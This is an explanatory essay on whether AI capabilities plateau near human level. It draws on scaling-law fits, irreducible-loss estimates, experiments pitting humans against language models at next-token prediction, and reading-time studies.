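# Do learned AI capabilities level off near human level? The evidence from scaling curves

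## What a plateau at human level would look like on a scaling curve

A scaling curve plots a machine-learning system's performance against what went into making it. The horizontal axis usually shows computing power ("compute"), the amount of training data, or the number of parameters in the model (the values that training adjusts). Sometimes it shows only the date. The vertical axis shows prediction error or a test score. The question is whether these curves bend or flatten when learned systems reach human performance and, where they do, whether human performance helps explain why.

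Part of the argument that AI will become far more intelligent than people depends on whether learned capabilities level off near human level. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided that argument into three premises: people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human; they will soon extend it into AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and that AI will soon lead to AI far more intelligent still. The second premise holds only if the method that produced human-level AI is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain in software has a similar limit, because past a certain point improving the simulation only makes it more faithful to the brain. Chalmers expected machine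 learning to be extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer.

Language models are hard to place in this division. Machine learning produces them, but they resemble the simulated brain in that they learn to continue text that people wrote.

### Loss and its floor

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model does this over a very large body of text while an algorithm adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that did come next. The loss, or cross-entropy, measures how well the model predicts. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

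*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". In this illustration, each word is one token and the probabilities are invented. The model gives 5% to "really" after "I", 20% to "like" after "I really", and 1% to "chocolate" after "I really like". The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 4.61, and their average, 3.07, is the loss. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, here about 21.5, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 21 or 22 equally likely words. A better model that gave 2% to "chocolate" would have a loss of 2.84 and a perplexity of 17.1. Some charts show "log-perplexity", which is the same as the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, treats the two measures as equivalent.

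No model can bring the loss on ordinary text to zero. Someone who has got as far as "I really like" may go on to chocolate or to trains, and nothing in the earlier words settles which. If there were exactly two continuations, equally likely, the best possible predictor would give each of them 50% and suffer a loss of 0.69 at that point. The average of this leftover uncertainty over a whole body of text is the text's entropy. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes the usual way of building it into a fitted curve:

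$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The first term, $E$, is the irreducible loss, which is the loss of an ideal model. The second term is the error from using a network of limited size, and the third is the error from limited training on a finite sample of text. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss. $E$ is an asymptote, a value that the curve approaches but does not pass. $E$ depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, not on any human reader's skill.

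### What ten times the compute buys

Forecasting language models from such curves owes much to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss followed a power law, meaning that multiplying parameters, data or compute by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, and the compute exponent assumes that developers divide their compute in the best way between a bigger model and more training. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the compute line stayed straight over eight orders of magnitude.

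Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end, but they said the lines must level off eventually because language has non-zero entropy. Their formulas omit $E$ and so in effect treat the whole loss as reducible, which mattered little while models were still far above the irreducible loss. They also said they had no solid theory of why the lines were straight. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes that as an open question. A scaling law is therefore an empirical fit that has held well so far, and it doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue.

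With the compute exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. This percentage is the same for a toy model as for the largest model ever trained. The table shows an invented model whose reducible loss starts at 1 and whose floor is 1.5. The last column shows the same model with a knee, an abrupt change of slope, where the exponent drops from 0.05 to 0.01.

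| Compute | Reducible loss, unbroken power law | Total loss with a floor of 1.5 | Reducible loss with a knee at 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.000 | 2.500 | 1.000 |
| 10× | 0.891 | 2.391 | 0.891 |
| 100× | 0.794 | 2.294 | 0.794 |
| 1,000× | 0.708 | 2.208 | 0.776 |
| 10,000× | 0.631 | 2.131 | 0.759 |

Before the knee, each tenfold increase removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, 11%. The absolute gains shrink, from 0.109 for the first increase to 0.077 for the fourth, so progress seems to be running out when the total loss is plotted on ordinary axes. This is all that "diminishing returns" means here. A plateau at human level would need a change like the one after the knee, where the share itself falls from 11% to about 2%. Telling the two apart requires subtracting the floor from the total loss and plotting the remainder on logarithmic scales. If the estimate of the floor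 is too low, a straight line seems to flatten, and if it is too high, the line seems to steepen downward.

The philosopher Toby Ord finds these returns dismal. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, about a million. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy, and computer scientists would rarely call such a problem tractable. GPT-3 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times that of GPT-3. In most fields, Ord observes, people who needed such increases to get a perceptible gain would conclude that their approach was scaling badly.

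The arithmetic is right, but each halving multiplies the cost by a million at every point on the line, so the cost gives no reason to expect a plateau at human level in particular. If money or electricity runs out, progress will stop at whatever level the budget reached, which might be below human performance or far above it. Ord also grants that developers had plenty of room to spend more, and that a system's value may rise much faster than its accuracy.

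Treating a halved loss as the natural unit of progress has another problem. Kaplan and colleagues imagine adding random tokens to every passage the model sees. This would raise the loss by a constant and shrink the percentage gains, though the model would be no worse at language. The distance from the noise floor matters more, and they suggest that even a small fall in that distance could mean a large gain in quality.

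### The argument for a plateau

Diminishing returns alone, then, give no reason to expect a bend at human level. Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *On the future of language models*, offers one. The essay starts from a familiar line of thought: nothing is special about human ability, so an AI that is improving quickly as it nears human level will probably keep going past it. Cotton-Barratt thinks this fails for "foundation models", language models that have had only pretraining, because they get their abilities by emulating people. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

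1. The training data are human output.
2. The best a learner can do with those data is to reproduce their distribution, that is, to give each continuation the probability it really has.
3. So the learner's capability converges on that of the people who wrote the data.

On this view, progress should slow somewhere near peak human performance, and it is a mistake in principle to project the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far beyond that level. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* similarly argues that an enormous model trained on vast amounts of human text would simulate human writing extremely accurately but still would not simulate the writing of superhumans.

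The first premise is mostly true, but the web also holds server logs, sensor readings and tables of experimental results, which people published but did not compose. A model trained on a weather station's output would become as accurate as the data and its own size allowed, regardless of how well people can guess the readings.

The second premise is sound for pretraining. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so any departure from them raises the loss, even a departure towards better answers than people give. The premise does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Cotton-Barratt therefore exempts further training on particular tasks, along with "scaffolding" (software that feeds a model prompts and combines its answers). Either might take a system past human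 level. The essay also exempts abilities that belong to the training process, such as how well it learns a language, but not knowledge the model picks up from the text, such as knowledge of the law.

Most of the dispute is over whether the conclusion follows. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The author can easily make this list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and must factor it to predict the next token, which is very hard. Similarly, researchers write a paper's results section after running the experiment, but a model must predict the results without running it. Predicting a writer's mistakes also takes more ability than making them,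 because the model must work out which mistakes that writer will make. The training objective therefore continues to reward ability beyond the point at which a model could pass for the author.

Cotton-Barratt accepts that a perfect predictor of human writing would have to be capable of harder tasks than people are, and might hold more implicit knowledge of the world than humanity understands. The plateau argument can therefore only be a claim about real networks, which fall well short of that ideal. They do a limited amount of calculation for each token, and Cotton-Barratt expects that even a model trained on all existing text would almost always fail to give, in one step, the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay made the related point that an incentive to become superhuman at prediction does not show that training will produce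 superhuman prediction. *quick thoughts on language models* puts the limit of next-token prediction far above human level but leaves open whether scaling current methods gets anywhere near it. The disagreement is therefore largely empirical, and scaling curves are relevant evidence.

A model could also keep getting better at predicting human text, even beyond human ability, while its own continuations of that text stay at a human standard. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to foresee their errors, and who makes those errors when she plays the part. The model's loss would keep falling, but the scores on its answers would plateau.

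### Which humans

"Human level" can mean the level of a typical person, an expert, or the best people working together, and these can be far apart. On a graph of scores for tax law questions, separate horizontal lines would show the levels of an ordinary adult, an experienced tax lawyer, and a team of specialists given a week per question. A curve that flattened at the lawyer's line would be far above the adult's line but still below the team's.

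The literature uses "human level" in more than one of these senses. Chalmers sets the threshold for AI at the average human and the threshold for the next stage at the most intelligent human. Cotton-Barratt writes of "peak" performance on a task, but also of models that emulate humanity's collective intelligence. The argument for a plateau does not by itself determine which of these levels a model would stop at. Without cues about the author, a model's predictions average over everyone who might have written a passage, which pulls them towards the typical writer, but a prompt that marks the passage as an expert's work pulls them towards the expert. Since the training text includes documents that several people spent weeks on, some of what the model learns to reproduce is the work of teams. A model might also match a specialist in every field at once, which no individual does, without beating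 the specialist in any of them.

If nobody specifies beforehand which group of people and which task "human level" refers to, a bend in the curve almost anywhere between the performance of an ordinary adult and that of a team of specialists will seem to confirm a plateau at human level.

### Three hypotheses on a graph

If there is a plateau at human level, scores should flatten near the line of some stated group of people. Scores on two tasks that humans do unequally well should level off at different heights, each near its own human line, and a model trained on the work of weaker performers should level off lower. (The clearest cases of learners that outdid their human teachers are in board games.) The prediction for the loss is less definite. If a model simply approaches the distribution of the text, the loss curve falls smoothly towards $E$. In a stronger version of the hypothesis, the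 curve has a knee above $E$, at the point where the model has learned everything a human-level reader could use and the remaining reducible loss is of the prime-factoring kind.

On the rival view, the curve also flattens, but the ceiling comes from something other than human ability, whether the entropy of the text, the supply of data, the computation a network can do per token, or the maximum score on a test. If so, the bend should stay in the same place when the human comparison group changes, but move when its actual cause changes.

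Kaplan and colleagues suggested where such a ceiling might lie. In their fits, compute-efficient training used new data so slowly that the lowest loss the data allowed fell only as the 0.03 power of compute, while the compute trend fell as the 0.05 power, so the two lines had to cross. They put the crossing at roughly $10^{12}$ parameters, $10^{12}$ tokens and a loss of 1.7, and conjectured that a model at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in natural language data. They used no measurement of human performance in this calculation. The compute at the crossing, 10,000 petaflop-days, is about $9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, though they warned that their figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. Training GPT-4 took around $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and Raschka reads the losses that OpenAI published for later models as evidence that pretraining has still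 not levelled off.

If there is no ceiling in the measured range, the line passes the human mark at an unchanged slope. This hypothesis covers only the range that someone has measured, so the line could still bend further on, just as Kaplan's straight lines were compatible with an eventual floor. Not every bend counts against the hypothesis. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes one at which the loss began to fall faster.

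Many familiar graphs cannot be used to distinguish between these hypotheses. If experts score 95% on a test with a maximum of 100%, any competent system's curve will flatten near the expert score, whichever hypothesis is true. A useful scale has to leave room above human performance. Loss may leave such room, but to find out, we would need to know how well people predict the same text.

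## People against models at predicting the next word

Language models are trained to predict the next word, and people can be tested on the same task. In 1951, long before these models existed, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried to measure the entropy of printed English by using people as stand-ins for an ideal predictor. His subjects read a passage up to some point and guessed the next letter until they got it right, then moved on to the letter after it. Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took.

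Those numbers hold as much information as the passage, because an identical twin of the guesser, who would try the same letters in the same order, could rebuild the text from a list such as 1, 1, 4, 1, 2. The entropy of the numbers is therefore an upper limit on the entropy of the text. Shannon found an upper limit of 1.3 bits per character and used the same numbers to derive a lower limit of 0.6. (A bit is the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2, and equals 0.69 of the natural-log units in the earlier examples.) Only the upper limit describes what people can do. It is the loss of a predictor that ranks letters as the subject did and knows how often each guess in the ranking is right. The lower limit restricts how much better an ideal predictor might be.

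Thomas Cover and Roger King turned the game into gambling in 1978. Before each character, the subject divided their capital among 27 symbols, the alphabet and the space, and the stake on the right symbol paid 27 for 1. Someone who had put a share $p$ of their money on it came out with $27p$ times as much as before. If $S_n$ is the capital after $n$ characters, starting from 1, the subject's average loss in bits is

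$$\log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

A subject who always spreads the money evenly breaks even, which corresponds to a loss of 4.75 bits. Cover and King's estimate for English was about 1.3 bits, at the top of Shannon's range. Their method measures a person's loss directly, but it also penalises bad calibration. Someone who ranks the letters well but always bets too much on the favourite will go broke, although the same person would do well in Shannon's game.

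### Where the figure of 12 came from

A commonly cited figure would put people well ahead of GPT-3. In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro gave human perplexity as about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the human figure to a 2017 paper by Shen and colleagues and rejected the figure. The serious problem is that the 2017 study didn't have anyone predict words. The two numbers also come from different collections of text, but this matters little.

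Shen and colleagues asked people to rate sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human), and divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s to get a score. They fitted a cubic curve to the scores and perplexities of the language models they had, the best of which was a small network of an older type. They then extended the curve far beyond those models to estimate a "human" perplexity of 12. At most, this number is a guess at how low a model's perplexity must go before its sentences pass for human ones.

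OpenAI had also published a human perplexity of about 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a test in which the reader must guess a single word from broad context. OpenAI gave no source for the figure, and Shlegeris and colleagues think it was an educated guess based on how the test's makers chose the passages. The test also covers a narrow selection of words, so it provides little evidence of how well people predict ordinary web text.

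### Sixty players and 18,530 guesses

For their first experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues built a website that showed a random stretch of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and asked the player for the single most likely next token. The site then revealed the right token and asked for the one after that. The 60 players, who were paid $30 an hour, were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and members of a Facebook group. They made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 got 56% on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has 125 million parameters, beat every player.

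Practice helped little. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which takes about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. An earlier study by Goldstein and colleagues found similar results on a podcast transcript, where the pooled guesses of 50 people scored 28% and GPT-2 scored 36%.

Part of the gap comes from the tokens themselves, which often split words in odd places that the players had not studied. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because the players no longer had to predict word fragments, or because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

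These players were not experts in the way chess grandmasters are, since nobody has spent years training to predict tokens and no competition has picked out the most talented people. Shlegeris and colleagues allow that, with enough practice, some people might beat GPT-2 small or even a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but they think it very unlikely that the best humans could beat substantially larger ones.

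### From paired comparisons to a human perplexity

Guessing the top token leaves out most of what a model is trained to do, which is to assign a probability to every possible next token. People cannot write down probabilities for some 50,000 tokens, and asking for the probability of the right one would give the answer away. In the second experiment, 54 people therefore saw prompts, each with two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They stated how likely each candidate was to be the real one, and made 1,640 comparisons over 120 prompts.

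An answer of 80% for one token and 20% for the other means that the player finds the first four times as likely. Call the real token $y$, the rival $x$ and this ratio $r(x,y)$. A person's probabilities for all tokens must add up to 1, so the ratios for the entire vocabulary would reveal $h(y)$, the probability that the person gives to the real token:

$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x r(x,y)}$$

Collecting them all would take 50,000 comparisons per prompt. But a few likely tokens make up most of the sum, and importance sampling takes advantage of that. GPT-2 small draws the rivals at random according to its own probabilities $g$, so likely tokens come up often. Dividing each ratio by $g(x)$ corrects for how often the model draws that rival, and the average of a few corrected ratios then estimates the full sum. Multiplying by $g(y)$ as well keeps the terms close to 1 wherever the person and the model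 agree, which makes the average steadier:

$$\frac{g(y)}{h(y)} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{g(y)}{g(x_i)}\, r(x_i,y)$$

The logarithm of this average is how much the person's loss on that token exceeds the model's. The researchers averaged this excess over all the prompts, added GPT-2 small's known loss, and took the exponential to get a perplexity.

One overconfident answer can greatly raise a person's measured loss, and people are generally bad at fine-grained probabilities. As an invented example, suppose the prompt is "I really like", the real next token is "trains", and GPT-2 small gives it 1%. The model samples "chocolate", which it gives 2%, as the rival token. A player who answers 80% for "chocolate" contributes $\frac{0.01}{0.02} \times 4 = 2$ to the average. If nine other comparisons contribute 1 each, the average is 1.1 and the person's loss is 0.10 above the model's.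 Another player also favors "chocolate" but answers 99%, which contributes 49.5. If the other nine comparisons are the same, the average rises to 5.85 and the excess loss to 1.77.

The form of the answers may also have inflated the estimate. Players had eleven options, from 1% to 99%, so a player who thought the real token a million times likelier than its rival could only give odds of 99 to 1. The researchers rounded the language models' ratios to the same eleven options to keep the comparison fair. Some players also found the scoring system hard to follow. A player who knows that one token came from GPT-2 small has a reason to mark down tokens which that model favours, distorting the ratios, so the researchers weighted the rewards to make ignoring this knowledge the best strategy. Unfamiliar tokens probably mattered less here, since the conclusions held when the researchers used only the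 84 prompts whose answer was a whole word.

The method also errs in the other direction, tending to underestimate everyone's loss. A few rare rivals would add enormous terms to the average, but they seldom turn up when each prompt has only about ten rivals. When the researchers tested the method on language models whose true loss they knew, its estimates were off by as much as 0.5 bits even with about 40 rivals. They judged the difference between people and models to be much larger than that. They also had to pool different players' answers as if everyone held the same probabilities, so the result is not the perplexity of any actual person.

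*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the blog post that first reported these experiments, said that people did worse than even a two-layer toy model. The reviewed paper is more cautious. It concludes that people are worse than GPT-2 small at judging one token against another, and that there is reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, although it has no good way to measure that perplexity precisely.

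Shannon's upper figure of 1.3 bits per character allows a rough check that doesn't depend on calibration. Tokens in the web text average 4.5 characters, so this is 5.85 bits per token, or a perplexity of about 58. On the Pile, a large mixed collection of English text, GPT-Neo-125M has a perplexity of about 29 and a related model with 6 billion parameters has about 12. By this comparison, people also do worse than the small model, though the 58 could be well off because the texts differ and Shannon had very few subjects.

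### What readers expect without being asked

A person's brain might predict words better than the person can report in a guessing game. Reading times provide partial evidence of these predictions, because people slow down at words they did not expect, even when not asked to guess. Researchers compare the slowdowns with a model's surprisal at each word, which is that word's contribution to the loss.

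*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) follows this comparison through the training of eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' developers trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order and saved copies along the way. The human data came from the Natural Stories Corpus, in which 181 people read ten stories, pressing a key for each new word, and the Dundee Corpus, in which an eye tracker recorded ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials.

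To measure the fit, Oh and Schuler first predicted reading times from simple facts such as a word's length and position in the sentence. They then added a model's surprisal and calculated how much the log-likelihood of the observed times rose. A bigger rise means the model's predictions match the readers' expectations more closely.

Most of the models matched readers best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. After that, the match got worse as perplexity kept falling. At the peak, a model's size made no systematic difference to how well it matched readers. By the end of training, the lower a model's perplexity, the worse it matched readers. In a second experiment with even smaller networks, the smallest never learned enough to match readers well, so a model needs some minimum size to reach the peak.

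The models' expectations most resembled people's early in training, and the models kept improving after that. If learning levelled off at human level, the curve should bend around that point. The point is not an exact marker of human accuracy, though, because it reflects how closely the models' expectations match people's, not which of them predicts better. Oh and Schuler also note that accounting for word frequency might move it. A small bend could also be hard to see, because loss falls steeply at the start of training and then slows regardless of where human level lies.

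Kaplan and colleagues' fits are better evidence on the last point. Their lines stayed straight for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on much the same kind of web text as Shlegeris and colleagues used in their games. If GPT-2 small already predicts better than people, models overtake people well inside that range, and the lines don't bend there. A bend at human level could have gone unnoticed only if people predict far better than any of these experiments suggests.

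### Where the models' advantage comes from

The worsening fit appears across model families. An earlier paper, *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022), compared 17 fully trained models of up to 66 billion parameters, and the smallest in each of three families matched readers best. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the explanation that the models had already seen the test passages. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) finds the same pattern in brain scans, and *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds the best match in models that behave like simple counts of short word sequences.

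Larger models underestimate how long people spend reading nouns, adjectives and especially names. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes one leading explanation, that for rare words, large models learn associations too complex for any person to pick up. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the models' advantage to memory. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model predicts "Tupelo", which many readers never knew or have forgotten. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models also keep everything earlier in a document available without decay. Unlike people, they predict the second copy almost perfectly when a long passage repeats word for word.

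Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary because most of the reading data come from ordinary texts not designed to test memory. If they are right, much of the superhuman part of the loss curve reflects knowing more facts and phrases than any reader and never losing track of them, which is a real advantage but different from reasoning better than people.

### Predicting text and producing it

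GPT-2 predicted text better than people but wrote it much worse, so a natural objection is that prediction is not the ability people care about. The original post on the guessing games largely accepts this. Much of the task is guessing sentence structure and word choice, which is of little use in most applications. A predictor has to give the right weight to every reasonable continuation, down to whether this author would write "big" or "large", while a writer needs only one. A small model that uses its capacity on these distinctions has less left for coherence.

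Some readers of the post preferred a different standard, by which a model reaches human level when judges cannot tell its writing from a person's. This standard is closer to what people want from a model, but it cannot help determine whether capabilities level off near human level. Humans meet it perfectly by definition, so every learner's score must level off at theirs.

A more damaging form of the objection is that the loss is an average over all words. One reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing the model cares whether it can name the country, but "rainy" and "capital" count just as much in the loss. GPT-2 could therefore be past human level on almost all text and still behind on the small part that people work hardest at, such as the answers to maths problems. Human level for those words lies at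 a different point on the curve, and they make up so little of the average that a bend there might not be visible. The curve's straight path past average human level is evidence against a general barrier at human prediction, but it can't exclude one on particular skills.

Yudkowsky claimed in that essay that the task itself has no such barrier. Besides the list of primes, he pointed to text that people took hours or days to write. Someone may spend an hour writing a rap battle, while GPT-4 has to predict each word of it in a couple of hundred steps of calculation. He concluded from such cases that the task GPTs train on is harder than being a human.

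Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, accepted that the task doesn't top out at human intelligence but thought this comparison was wrong. Human brains also try to predict what their senses will deliver, and doing this perfectly is as unlimited a task as GPT's. (*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison with brains.) Kulveit focused instead on how a system uses its limited resources. Predicting a person's random slips would take a lot of resources and gain little, so a limited model will improve in ways that take fewer. The reading studies fit this view, since the gains they found beyond human prediction are largely in names and facts, not in anything like factoring primes.

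Paul Christiano, who had suggested the method behind the human perplexity estimate, agreed with Yudkowsky that GPTs would become much smarter than humans in the limit, but doubted that much follows for models far from that limit. For example, suppose each player in rock paper scissors sees the opponent's move beforehand, encrypted with a strong cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, but a program can win a third of its games without doing anything difficult.

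Christiano also proposed a test of where a model's ability comes from. The model predicts the outcome of a news story directly, then predicts what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from reasoning steps copied from people. He expected each method to be better in some respects. Direct prediction draws on tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he thought copied reasoning was more useful for most economically valuable work. A ceiling near human level is easier to imagine for copied reasoning, and the average loss does not separate that ability from direct prediction.

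## Estimates of the lowest loss any model could reach

The irreducible loss is the lowest loss any model could reach. If it depended on how capable the people who wrote the text were, it would itself be a kind of human-level plateau. Its exact level also affects whether progress seems to be slowing.

Most estimates come from fitting the formula given in the first section, $L(N,D) = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, to the losses of many trained models. Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after a 70-billion-parameter model that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. They chose the model's size and the amount of text after training more than 400 smaller models.

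### What the floor depends on

The Chinchilla formula is an empirical fit, but the idea of a floor rests on an exact identity. Suppose that after some context the next token is $y$ with true probability $p(y)$, and a model gives it probability $q(y)$. The model's expected loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y) + \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the next token. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Averaged over all contexts, the entropy is the irreducible loss and the divergence is the reducible loss (Majumdar 2026, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*).

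In the earlier example, "I really like" has two equally likely continuations, "chocolate" and "trains". If a model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, its expected loss is 0.916, of which 0.693 is entropy and 0.223 is divergence. A better model could remove only the divergence, so the lowest possible loss is 0.693.

More context could lower the entropy. If an earlier sentence mentions a childhood spent on station platforms, "trains" might follow 90% of the time, and the entropy would fall to 0.325. It would fall because the model has more information to predict from, even though the author is no more capable.

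A more skilled author can raise or lower the floor. If a writer always multiplies correctly, the answers have zero entropy given the questions, and random mistakes would raise it. But a gifted novelist is probably harder to predict than a writer of form letters. A log of fair coin tosses has an entropy of 0.693 nats per toss whoever writes it down. A person guessing the next word is also a $q$, so human perplexity includes that person's divergence from the text.

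The identity requires the true probabilities $p$ to exist. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, point out that natural language has no true generative model to define them, so its entropy has no intrinsic definition. A long passage usually occurs only once, with one continuation. In practice, researchers extrapolate the losses of a family of models and treat the asymptote as the entropy. But the asymptote also depends on how much context those models see and on what such models cannot learn at any size. Barkeshli and colleagues got a floor of 3.18 on educational web pages from shallow networks that saw at most 100 tokens of context. A deeper network with a longer context could go lower on the same pages.

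### One model, two distances to the floor

Hoffmann and colleagues' paper gives $E$ as 1.69. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked this estimate for the research group Epoch AI. They reconstructed the data from a published scatter plot in which the colour of each point showed a model's loss, which let them read the losses to within about 0.01. After dropping five outliers, they fitted the formula to 240 models and got an $E$ of 1.82. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, their constants give

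$$1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}} = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974$$

The table compares this with the original constants, using both the values printed in the paper and the more precise ones that Besiroglu and colleagues found in its source files.

| Constants | Floor $E$ | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Distance to floor | Predicted loss |
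|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 | 1.921 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.974 |

The predicted losses are within 3% of one another, but the distance to the floor is 57% larger with the printed constants and 45% larger with the unrounded ones than with the refit. Limited model size adds almost the same loss in every row, so the disagreement is about how much more the model would have gained from unlimited text.

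The refit is better supported. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original fitting program also stopped too early because the team averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The published formula also gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit gives about 20, the ratio Chinchilla itself used. The refit's estimate of the floor still has a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of the remaining distance.

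The choice of floor matters more at larger scales. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data, the unrounded original constants give a predicted loss of 1.806, which is below the refit's floor.

The gap between the two floors is also wide enough to make steady improvement look like leveling off. If the refit is right, the true reducible loss falls by 56% each time parameters and data both grow tenfold. An analyst who subtracts 1.693 instead of 1.817 leaves 0.124 of irreducible loss in the remainder. That remainder falls by 31% at the first step and by 20% at the next, even though the true reducible loss falls by 56% both times.

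### The floor and the cost of progress

Leaving out the floor also distorts the curve. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without the floor, $E$. Without it, the exponent for model size was little more than half as large, and the mean squared error of the fit was almost ten times as large. This happens because a power law plus a constant curves on logarithmic axes, and the best straight line through it is too shallow. In the invented example from the first section, with a floor of 1.5 and a true exponent of 0.05, a line through the total loss at the two ends would have an exponent of only 0.017.

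Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent of 0.05, which they fitted without $E$, therefore probably understates how fast the reducible loss falls. In the Chinchilla formula, when developers divide compute in the best way between size and data, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of

$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The compute exponent for reducible loss is 0.178 with the refitted constants. Ten times the compute therefore removes about a third of the reducible loss, not 11%, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute. Ord's factor of a million was for halving the total loss. On this fit, the total loss can't be halved from Chinchilla's level, however much compute is used. The returns look much less dismal once the floor is subtracted, though this depends on the estimate of the floor being right.

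### Different formulas, different floors

The estimated floor depends on the formula as well as the data. For *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.219, while the Farseer formula, in which the data exponent changes with model size, gave 0.0000008. Both fitted well, with average errors of 1.03% for Chinchilla and 0.82% for Farseer.

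Luo and colleagues then tested the formulas on three larger training runs. The best reached a loss of 0.254. Farseer's prediction was off by 0.1% and Chinchilla's by 3.4%, so Farseer extrapolates better over this range. But the Chinchilla formula implies that only 14% of that model's loss is reducible, while Farseer implies that nearly all of it is. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, Farseer predicts a loss of about 0.075, a third of the lowest loss the Chinchilla formula allows. Such a model would be more than 100 times the size of any in the study, so the runs don't show which formula is right at that scale.

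Luo and colleagues defend a floor near zero by arguing that a passage of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in a finite collection, so within that collection the passage determines the next token. This only means that a model could memorise its training data. The test used private code that the models had not seen, and in a new file the code so far can be unique and still leave several reasonable next lines.

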